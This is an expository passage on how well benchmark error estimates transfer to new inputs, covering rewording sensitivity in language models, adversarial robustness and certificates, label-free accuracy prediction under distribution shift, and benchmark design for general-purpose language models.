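For a language model, the closest equivalent to a small change in an image is a new wording with the same meaning. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). One language model reworded each problem and a second discarded versions whose correct answer had changed, which left about 20 rewordings per problem on average. A third marked the tested models' answers.

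For each model and benchmark, they calculated two figures besides ordinary accuracy. The worst case counts a problem as correct only if the model solved the original and every rewording. The best case counts it as correct if the model solved at least one version.

| Model and benchmark | Worst case | Original wording | Best case | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 on GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 61.0 points |
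| GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% | 73.6 points |
| Mistral-7B on MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% | 46.6 points |

The span is the best case minus the worst, which equals the share of problems that a model got right in at least one wording and wrong in at least one other. It averaged 74.7 points over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

The worst case picks a wording for each problem after seeing which wordings the model got wrong, so the 75-point span doesn't mean that rewording the benchmark would move a model's score by 75 points. Suppose a model has an independent 95% chance of solving each of a problem's 21 versions. Its expected accuracy would be 95% on any reworded benchmark, but it would solve all 21 versions of a problem only $0.95^{21} \approx 34\%$ of the time. It would almost always solve at least one, so the span between the best and worst cases would be 66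 points, and adding more rewordings can only widen it.

The effect of one random rewording matters more to an ordinary user. In an analysis with roughly 13 rewordings per problem, answers to 67.2% of problems changed between right and wrong at least once. A single random rewording caused such a change in only 30% of those problems, or about a fifth of all problems. Some of these changes cancel out, because a rewording can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

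The size of the span also depends on the language models that write, check and mark the rewordings. With other models in these roles, the average was between 60 and 62 points. Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings or the marking. Some of the rewordings are more than paraphrases. For example, turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, but even adding whitespace made 11.7% wrong.

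Thakur and colleagues emphasise that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain when problems are reworded. This is largely because a model that already solves 93.4% of the problems can gain at most 6.6 points. Their finding about confidence is more useful. Rewording made models get 18.5% of their most confident correct answers wrong, so confidence is a limited guide to which answers are fragile.

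### Smaller effects with random rewordings

Accuracy changes much less in studies that don't select the worst wording. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two models with 7 billion parameters by between 6 and 10 points. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition lowered accuracy by 10 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 3.3 points for one with 375 billion. The competition has only 30 problems, so the larger model's drop amounts to one problem.

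Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On average, models answered 70–85% of the questions the same way in every version. When the researchers chose a version of each question at random, most models scored lower than on the original wording. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9, so fewer than 5% of model pairs swapped places.

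Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how its answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions around the questions in 12 ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions under a rigid scoring method that missed some correct answers. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation across versions was only about half a percentage point.

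Yet human markers who checked 50 of these questions found that the answers to 14% of them changed between right and wrong at least once, so the average can be very stable while individual answers are not. These studies suggest that the benchmark score is too high by a few points, sometimes ten, for someone who words questions without regard to the model's answers. The score is of little use for predicting the model's accuracy when someone can try many wordings and pick one.

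### Training against small changes

One reply is that developers can restore the fifth premise near each input through adversarial training, in which the developer searches around each training image for a small change that increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed image. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.51% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.81% to 83.51%.

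Later methods do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, so its error rate on them was 0.5%, compared with 6.4% for the robust model. Part of this gap comes from differences in the models' designs. The table includes a robust model only if Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

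| Images | Largest change to a pixel | Robust models | Average loss in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

Yang and colleagues argue that this tradeoff isn't inevitable, because a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. They blame current training methods, which fit the training images much better than new ones. Bunzel's comparison shows that developers still faced the tradeoff years later, but it doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' argument.

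### Certificates

Measured accuracy under attack can also be too high, since a better attack may find errors that the old one missed. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its output $f(x)$ is positive and "no" when it is negative. If the output can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance, a number called a Lipschitz constant, then the answer can't change within a radius of

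$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

With an output of 0.6 and $K = 2$, the radius is 0.3. Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid $K$, but often one that is far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a product of about 58, which would cut the radius to about 0.01. Developers therefore build the network from layers that hardly stretch distances. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that certifying an answer then takes one run of the network. Randomised smoothing, an alternative, averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

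These restrictions have made networks less accurate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that earlier certified models struggled to fit even small image collections. Its design works with 1 to 2 billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8%.

The share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate gives an error estimate that remains valid for some selected inputs. The answer must also be correct because a certificate doesn't prove that it is. Suppose a model classifies 60% of test images correctly, but only 45% have both a correct answer and a certificate. An attacker starts with random images from the validated distribution and can't move them further than the certified radius or change their correct labels. Apart from sampling error, the model's error on the altered images should be at most about 55%, compared with 40% on unaltered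 images.

The guarantee also depends on how one measures distance. A person would ignore a scanner speck that turns one white pixel black, but it changes that pixel by the full range of 1, ten times the size of the usual attack on MNIST. Yang and colleagues caution that such distances cover only a small part of the possible attacks. A certificate for pixel changes does not protect against a reworded question.

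## Predicting error on shifted inputs without labels

Evaluators can accept that a model's error has probably changed on new inputs and try to predict the new error, usually from models' answers to unlabelled new inputs. This is an alternative to arguing from resemblance that the old error estimate still applies. Evaluators don't need to find clusters or decide which inputs are novel, but they have to rely on regularities that researchers have seen in other models or on other data.

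### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted inputs against its accuracy on inputs from the training distribution. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the number of standard deviations below which that share of a bell curve lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With $a$ as the slope and $b$ as the intercept, the line is

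$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + b$$

One example is CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for neural networks. A network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a probit of 1.28, so its probit on the new photographs should be 0.842 × 1.28 − 0.216 = 0.86, or an accuracy of about 81%. The total variation bound could give only a range around 90%.

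The table shows how well a line fitted different shifts. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the models' new accuracies, on the probit scale, that the line explains.

| Original inputs | New inputs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another repeat of the collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the collection | 0.996 |
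| Satellite images from 2002–2013 (FMoW) | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | Other cameras, with pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | Other cameras, with models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise added to each pixel | 0.44 |

Training a model for longer, giving it more data from the same distribution, or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved it off the line. Networks trained only on ImageNet and tested on the CIFAR-10 classes followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on old and new photographs. So a line fitted to one kind of model may give the wrong forecast for another.

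Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\|\theta\|)$. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so that movement hardly matters, which leaves

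$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)$$

If $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, every classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to about 92%, whatever its weights. The argument fails if the direction isn't independent of the classifier, for example because an adversary chose it. It also fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, as random pixel noise does. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

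### Equal scores, different errors

The line almost completely disappeared for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for tumour detection in which the new images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95% on the new one. These differences remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced but did not eliminate them.

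D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. The training data and the test score do not determine which of many possible rules a model has learned, and these rules can agree on the old inputs but differ on new ones. An evaluator who knew only that a model scored 95% on data from the original hospitals could not have said whether it would be useful at the new one.

Even where a line exists, fitting it requires labels for some shifted inputs. An evaluator who has those labels could measure the model's error on those inputs, so the line saves work mainly when they want to predict the error of more models on the same shift.

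### Agreement instead of accuracy

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without these labels. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires only inputs. Agreement on old and new inputs lay on a line when accuracy did, and not otherwise. When both lay on a line, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

| New inputs | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement |
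|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| FMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. The evaluator runs several networks on the old test inputs and on the new, unlabelled ones.
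2. For each pair of networks, they calculate the agreement on both sets.
3. They fit a line to these pairs on the probit scale, and distrust the method if the fit is poor.
4. They put each network's measured accuracy on the old inputs into this line to predict its accuracy on the new ones.

For the network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line predicts 81.4% on CIFAR-10.1, less than a point above the accuracy line's prediction. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points on datasets where agreement lies on a line. That figure seems optimistic for CIFAR-10.2, the only strongly linear case in the table where the two slopes differed significantly. For the same network on CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line predicts 80.2% and the accuracy line predicts 75.7%.

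It isn't obvious why the two lines should match. For other models, such as random forests, agreement often lay on a line too, but with a different slope and intercept. The method therefore depends on an empirical finding about neural networks.

### Counting doubtful answers

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs only one model. The evaluator chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old test inputs below it equals the model's error on those inputs. If the error is 10%, the threshold is the 10th percentile of confidence. If the model's confidence is below this threshold on 25% of the new inputs, the predicted error is 25%.

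The method doesn't require every answer below the threshold to be wrong. For any threshold $t$, the true error is

$$\Pr(\text{conf} < t) + \Pr(\text{wrong},\ \text{conf} \ge t) - \Pr(\text{right},\ \text{conf} < t)$$

The evaluator chose $t$ so that the last two terms cancel out on the old inputs. The forecast is exact if they also cancel out on the new inputs. Suppose the forecast is 25%, and 5% of the new inputs get a right answer with low confidence. If another 5% get a wrong answer with high confidence, the error is 25%, as forecast. If 15% do, the error is 35%.

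A single threshold can also be wrong for individual classes. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that distinguishes land birds from water birds and found confident mistakes much more often in one class than in the other. If the more error-prone class becomes more common, the balance between the two terms changes. The paper's method instead learns which regions of logit space tend to contain correct answers.

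Published figures for ATC's accuracy differ widely. Liu and colleagues found an average error of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.1, 4.6 on CIFAR-10.2 and almost 6 on product reviews with a changed mix of groups. For those reviews, estimating accuracy as the model's average confidence gave an error of only about 4 points.

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an error of 12 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10. They included networks from different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator who read only one of these papers could easily misjudge how far to trust the method.

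### Results on more kinds of shift

Agreement and ATC are several years old, and newer methods have improved on them only modestly. Li and colleagues compared their own method, FRAP, with nine existing ones (counting two variants of ATC separately) on 18 groups of shifted images. FRAP combines the model's output probabilities with those of CLIP and uses the result in place of the correct answers. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

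| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting in the manner of Mandoline | 13.8 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| Confidence optimal transport with thresholding (COTT) | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| FRAP with random numbers in place of CLIP's outputs | 8.1 |

COTT compares the mix of a model's answers on the new inputs with the mix of correct answers in the old data. If 10% of the old inputs were cats and the model now labels 30% of inputs as cats, at least 20% of its answers must be wrong, provided the true share of cats hasn't changed. FRAP gave the best forecast on six of the 18 groups. On shifted handwritten digits, its forecast was off by more than 12 points, while average confidence was off by 2.

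*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, of ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It uses rank correlation to score each method, which is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly by accuracy, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if it reverses the true ranking. It counts a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation is above 0.7.

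| New inputs | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Chest x-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

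Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Nine of the ten methods were effective on synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only four were effective on corrupted ImageNet photographs and two on a smaller version of that dataset. Earlier papers had mostly tested on synthetic corruptions, so their results provide little evidence of how effective the methods are on natural shifts.

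The last two rows are single subgroups on which models often fail. Models that have learned to associate blond hair with women tend to misclassify blond men with high confidence, so ATC fails on this subgroup. COTT probably reverses the order because more accurate models predict "blond" more often, since that is always the correct answer in this subgroup. This moves their mix of answers away from the mix in the old data, so COTT predicts a higher error for them.

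A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a method that always predicted half the true error would have a perfect score. Where accuracy on shifted inputs rises linearly with ordinary test accuracy, an evaluator could rank the models just as well by ordinary test accuracy, which is not among the ten methods compared.

A study of chest x-rays shows why that baseline matters. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, ranked 44 models by how well they would do on x-rays from other sources. Their score needs no new inputs at all. It compares a model's outputs for two x-rays of the same patient with its outputs for x-rays of two different patients:

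$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference, same patient}}{\text{average squared difference, different patients}}$$

If the averages are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. The idea is that a good model's output should depend on the patient's condition and not on how the hospital took the x-ray. STAMP had an average rank correlation of 0.715 with performance on the new x-rays, compared with 0.380 for ATC and 0.320 for agreement. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ATC and agreement, because they predict accuracy and the study measured performance by AUROC.

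On three of the four collections, a model's ordinary test AUROC predicted its AUROC on the new data at least as well as STAMP did, with probit-scale correlations of 0.79 to 0.83 against 0.71 to 0.76, though the difference was not statistically significant. A score that uses only old data is the same for every hospital, so it may help someone choose between models but can't be used to identify a particular hospital where a model will perform poorly.

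### Lines that bend or reverse

Spurious correlations, such as the one between hair colour and sex, can also turn the line into a curve. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several image collections with a majority and a minority group. In one collection, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. With such a misleading cue, minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy followed a curve, even on the probit scale. On part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. In collections without a misleading cue, the probit scale turned the curve into a line.

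If a misleading cue leads every network to label outdoor cats as dogs, the networks agree perfectly on those images and are all wrong. Liang and colleagues found that the curve for agreement lay above the curve for accuracy in all three collections with such a cue, so the agreement method would have overestimated accuracy in each.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, reversed the usual positive correlation between accuracy on the old distribution and accuracy on the new one. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour was a clue to whether a digit was below 5, gave some training digits the wrong label, and trained networks until they fitted every label. In the new test set, the labels were correct and colour was a weaker clue. Networks that were more accurate on the old distribution were also more accurate on the new one when few training labels were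 wrong, but less accurate when many were.

The same reversal occurred in an experiment on satellite images with more than 400 networks, but only when the networks had memorised the wrong labels. Networks that had not fully memorised them still showed a positive, though weaker, relationship. The label noise was severe (probability 0.5), so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

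Their explanation, proved for linear classifiers, is that memorising wrong labels gives small weights to many irrelevant features. If 400 such features each have a weight of 0.01, and the shift moves each of them by one unit in the harmful direction, the classifier's output changes by 4, which is enough to overturn a correct answer with a margin of 3. On the old inputs, the same features vary in both directions and their effects largely cancel out. More training data can make the problem worse because it adds wrong labels to memorise.

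### Why every method needs an assumption

These failures are not just defects of particular methods. Let $B$ be the set of new inputs for which the evaluator assumes nothing about the correct answers, and let $b$ be their share of all new inputs. Consider two possible worlds that differ only in the correct answers to the inputs in $B$. If the model is right about all of these inputs in the first world and wrong about all of them in the second, then its total error is $r$ in the first and $r + b$ in the second.

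The old labelled data, the new unlabelled inputs and the model's answers are identical in both worlds, so any method must give the same forecast $e$ in both. The two forecast errors add up to at least the distance between the true values:

$$|e - r| + |r + b - e| \ge b$$

At least one of them is therefore $b/2$ or more. In the hypothetical benchmark with a fifth, untested cluster, $b$ was 10% and the error lay between 17.3% and 27.3%. A prediction at the midpoint can be off by up to 5 points, and no method can guarantee a closer one without a further assumption. If the evaluator assumes nothing about any of the new inputs, $b$ is 100%, and no method has a better worst case than always predicting 50%.

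More unlabelled inputs can't help, since the two worlds would still look the same. Checking that agreement lies on a line can't help either, because agreement depends only on the models' answers, so the line would fit equally well in both worlds. The check is useful because accuracy and agreement have tended to behave alike in past experiments.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for models that return a set of plausible answers, which must include the correct one with a given probability for every class. They construct two scenarios with the same labelled old data and the same distribution of new inputs, but different correct answers for the new inputs. A method that meets the requirement in both scenarios must return unnecessarily large sets in one. They stress that this doesn't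 rule out guarantees under assumptions that link the old and new data, for instance that each input keeps the same correct answer and that no input becomes more than a fixed number of times as common as before.

### The term that needs labels

Ben-David and colleagues had derived a bound that contains the missing information as a separate term. Let $D_P(h,h')$ be the share of old inputs on which two rules $h$ and $h'$ disagree, and $D_Q(h,h')$ the share of new ones. Let $h^*$ be the rule, among those the learner could choose, with the lowest sum of errors on old and new inputs, and call this sum $\lambda$:

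$$\lambda = R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$$

If $h$ is wrong on a new input, then either $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ is wrong too, so $R_Q(h) \le D_Q(h,h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$. Similarly, if $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ on an old input, at least one of them is wrong, so $D_P(h,h^*) \le R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Together these give

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \left[D_Q(h,h^*) - D_P(h,h^*)\right] + \lambda$$

The first term is the ordinary error estimate. Nobody knows $h^*$, but the term in brackets can't exceed the largest such difference for any two rules the learner could choose, and estimating that takes only unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues' bound uses this worst case, so it holds for every rule at once but is often too loose to be useful.

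*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) refines Rosenfeld and Garg's tighter version of the bound. This version keeps the actual model $h$ and trains a second network, the critic, to agree with $h$ on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones, much as Rejectron searches for a disagreeing rule. Suppose the model's test error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 30% of new ones. The bound is then 5% + (30% − 2%) = 33%, plus about 3 points for sampling error with 10,000 inputs of each kind.

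This assumes that the critic disagrees with the model at least as much as $h^*$ does. Mishra and Liu point out that the critic can make the estimate needlessly pessimistic where old and new inputs overlap, because its two objectives conflict there. They remove the reward for disagreeing on those inputs and report tighter bounds that remained reliable on several real datasets.

Neither version can estimate $\lambda$, because calculating it requires correct answers for the new inputs. Mishra and Liu follow Rosenfeld and Garg in setting it to zero, assuming that a single rule is correct for both old and new inputs. If Americans and Europeans write different digits with the same stroke, no rule based on shape alone can be right for both groups, so $\lambda$ is above zero.

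Allowing more complicated rules could make $\lambda$ smaller, because they can fit the old and new answers separately when the inputs don't overlap. But it also makes it easier to find a rule that disagrees with the model on the new inputs, so the other term grows.

### Labelling some of the new inputs

An evaluator who labels a random sample of the new inputs can measure the error directly, without assuming anything about the shift. A small sample is often enough to match the accuracy of label-free methods. If the true error is 20%, an estimate from $n$ labelled inputs is wrong by about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$ on average. With 25 labels, the average miss is 6.4 percentage points, about the same as the 6.5 that Li and colleagues report for FRAP. It takes about 250 labels to match the 2 points that Baek and colleagues report for agreement.

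Forecasting error without labels is most useful when labels are very expensive, as with tissue images that only a pathologist can read, or arrive too late, as with a prediction about next year. A few labels can still be used to check the forecast. If the model's error is forecast to be 10% and it gets 25 of 100 labelled inputs wrong, the forecast is almost certainly too low, because a model with a 10% error rate would make that many mistakes in fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 100 inputs.

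A small labeled sample says much less about error on individual parts of the new distribution than about overall error. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating overall error to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 740 labels. Estimating the error of ten classes that precisely, with 95% confidence in all ten estimates at once, takes about 1,200 labels per class, or 12,000 in total. If one class makes up 1% of the inputs, the evaluator has to label around 120,000 random inputs to find 1,200 from that class, unless they can pick out likely members before labeling.

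Han and colleagues show that some such cost is unavoidable for prediction sets that must be reliable for every class. With $K$ classes and a tolerance of $\epsilon$ on each class's confidence threshold, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

$$\frac{K \log K}{\epsilon^2}$$

Halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels, as it does for an ordinary benchmark. If the inputs keep changing, the evaluator has to keep labelling them or forecast the error from dated scores.

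## Benchmarks for general-purpose language models

A digit reader has one task, so an evaluator can roughly describe the inputs it will receive. People ask a general-purpose language model to write, translate, program and give advice, so it is much harder to say which distribution its error estimate should cover. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that no fixed benchmark can represent all these uses. Reporting several benchmarks helps only partly, because nobody can test every task, and the problems people bring may be easier or harder than benchmark problems on the same subject.

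Benchmark authors choose their questions, often because they are easy to mark or because current models get them wrong, so the questions aren't a random sample of what people ask. NIST's generalized accuracy treats the questions as a sample from a wider population of similar ones. For a set of competition problems, that population is roughly the other problems the authors would have accepted, which may have little in common with what users ask.

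The choice of questions can change the measured error a lot. In an earlier version of the same paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe how question writers make questions harder by packing several simple tasks into one. Suppose a model gets 97% of simple additions right, and each benchmark question contains ten additions that must all be correct. The model will pass about 74% of these questions ($0.97^{10}$), so its measured error is 26%, while a user who asks for one addition at a time will see an error of 3%.

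### Outside the training data or outside the benchmark

MNIST's training and test digits come from the same mixture, so an input unlike one set is also unlike the other. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, often undisclosed, and evaluators test them on questions from other sources. An input can therefore resemble the benchmark questions but not the training data, or the reverse.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes OpenAI-Proof QA as a private set of questions that OpenAI uses to test its models. If the questions have never leaked, they are inside the benchmark but outside the training data. By contrast, the request "Make up sentences with this word: impartial" comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. A model trained on WildChat may well have seen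 this request, although it is far outside any mathematics benchmark.

An error estimate applies to inputs like those in the benchmark, so whether it extends to a new input depends on how far that input is from the benchmark. Distance from the training data mainly affects how large the error is. The novelty scores for maps and materials measure distance from the training data, which an outside evaluator can't calculate if the developer keeps the data secret. The evaluator can still measure how far a new prompt is from the benchmark questions.

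Secret training data causes a further problem if it contains the benchmark, because the model is then tested on questions it was trained on. Suppose a model was trained on 60% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, but only 70% of the others. It scores 85% on the benchmark, but its accuracy on new questions from the same distribution is 70%. The benchmark therefore overestimates its accuracy by 15 percentage points, even without any distribution shift.

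### Training on other people's prompts

WildChat records when each user wrote and roughly where they were, which makes it possible to study how prompts differ in real use. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided its English prompts in three ways:

- by time, into 12 periods between April 2023 and May 2024;
- by user group, according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day;
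- by place, into nine regions such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on prompts from one part of the data and OpenAI models' answers to them, then tested each model on prompts from another part. They also trained an "oracle" from the same base model on prompts that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o judged whether the model or its oracle gave the better answer to each of 100 prompts, in 192 combinations of training and test data.

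The table averages the results over the three base models. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are, and random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

| Training prompts came from | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier period | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| A different user group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| A different place | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

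The average loss rate is 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large drop in performance. But a loss rate only measures how often a model's answer was worse, so a model could lose most comparisons by a small margin. The time results also aren't directly comparable with the others. The oracle for a later period was trained on everything up to that period, including the months used to train the model it was compared with, so the two models had much more in common than in the other comparisons.

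MAUVE predicts the losses poorly. Of the three kinds of shift, the one between user groups had the most similar prompts, but models trained on the wrong group lost almost as often as those trained on the wrong place. For shifts over time, similarity fell and losses rose as the gap between training and testing grew, so MAUVE may be more useful for comparing shifts of the same kind.

The experiment measures how well training transfers, not how well a score transfers. Suppose a model answers 80% of prompts well both in its own group and in a new one, while the oracle answers 90% well in the new group. Where the two differ, the oracle's answer is usually the better one, but the model's 80% score is still accurate for the new group. If both models answered only 60% well in the new group, the first model would do as well as the oracle, but its original score would be 20 points too high.

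Seegmiller and Preum did not test whether scores transfer, which would have required comparing each model's quality on its own prompts and on the new ones. Their results show that these groups of prompts differ in ways that affect what a model needs to learn, which is a good reason to measure error separately for each group, particularly for small models with a specialised set of users. A large model trained on many kinds of prompts may be less sensitive to the differences.

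### Trees of capabilities

Evaluators can also divide a benchmark by the skill each question requires. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements in the MATH benchmark, but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that need trigonometry. A user with only trigonometry problems should expect about twice the error rate of one with only combinatorics problems (51% compared with 25%).

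Their method builds a tree of such skills:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. K-means divides the questions into clusters, divides each cluster again, and continues until every question is on its own.
4. A language model writes a description of each cluster, starting from the smallest.

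The evaluator can then calculate accuracy at every level of the tree. The method labels a cluster a weakness if its accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold and its larger subclusters are also below that threshold. The second condition prevents the method from labeling all of algebra a weakness when the model fails only at abstract algebra.

Because the clusters come from descriptions of the questions, the evaluator doesn't need access to the tested model's representation and can use the same tree for every model. The clusters depend on the language model that writes the descriptions, though. Searching many clusters also produces some false alarms by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this, and leave users to choose a stricter threshold.

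They tested whether the weaknesses carried over to other benchmarks. They placed each new question in the tree by assigning it to the nearest cluster at each level, then checked how well models did on questions in weak and strong clusters. Clusters that were weak or strong on MATH generally remained so on CollegeMath, and the same was true of clusters from WildChat on two other collections of conversations, ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena.

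This is evidence that the type of task helps predict error outside the original benchmark. But accuracy generally staying below a threshold is a weaker result than a constant error rate, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how accurate forecasts from the tree would have been. The new benchmarks also resembled the old ones. A question about cooking would still be assigned to a cluster in the MATH tree, so an evaluator also needs to check whether a question is unlike those used to build the tree.

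A model can also score badly in a cluster because of how its answers are judged. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers. In one cluster of requests about ethical and inclusive communication, much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

### Predicting success from the demands of a question

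Zhou and colleagues use scales instead of clusters. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the volume of work. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to a top level of 5 or above. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics.

A model's ability can be measured on the same scales, as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. In the paper's example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. Comparing abilities with demands can therefore predict the result on a single question and explain a likely failure, even if no earlier question had the same combination of demands.

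Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, to predict whether the model would succeed on a question. Each forest received the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this approach with a random forest that received averaged word embeddings of the question, and with a language model they fine-tuned to make the same prediction.

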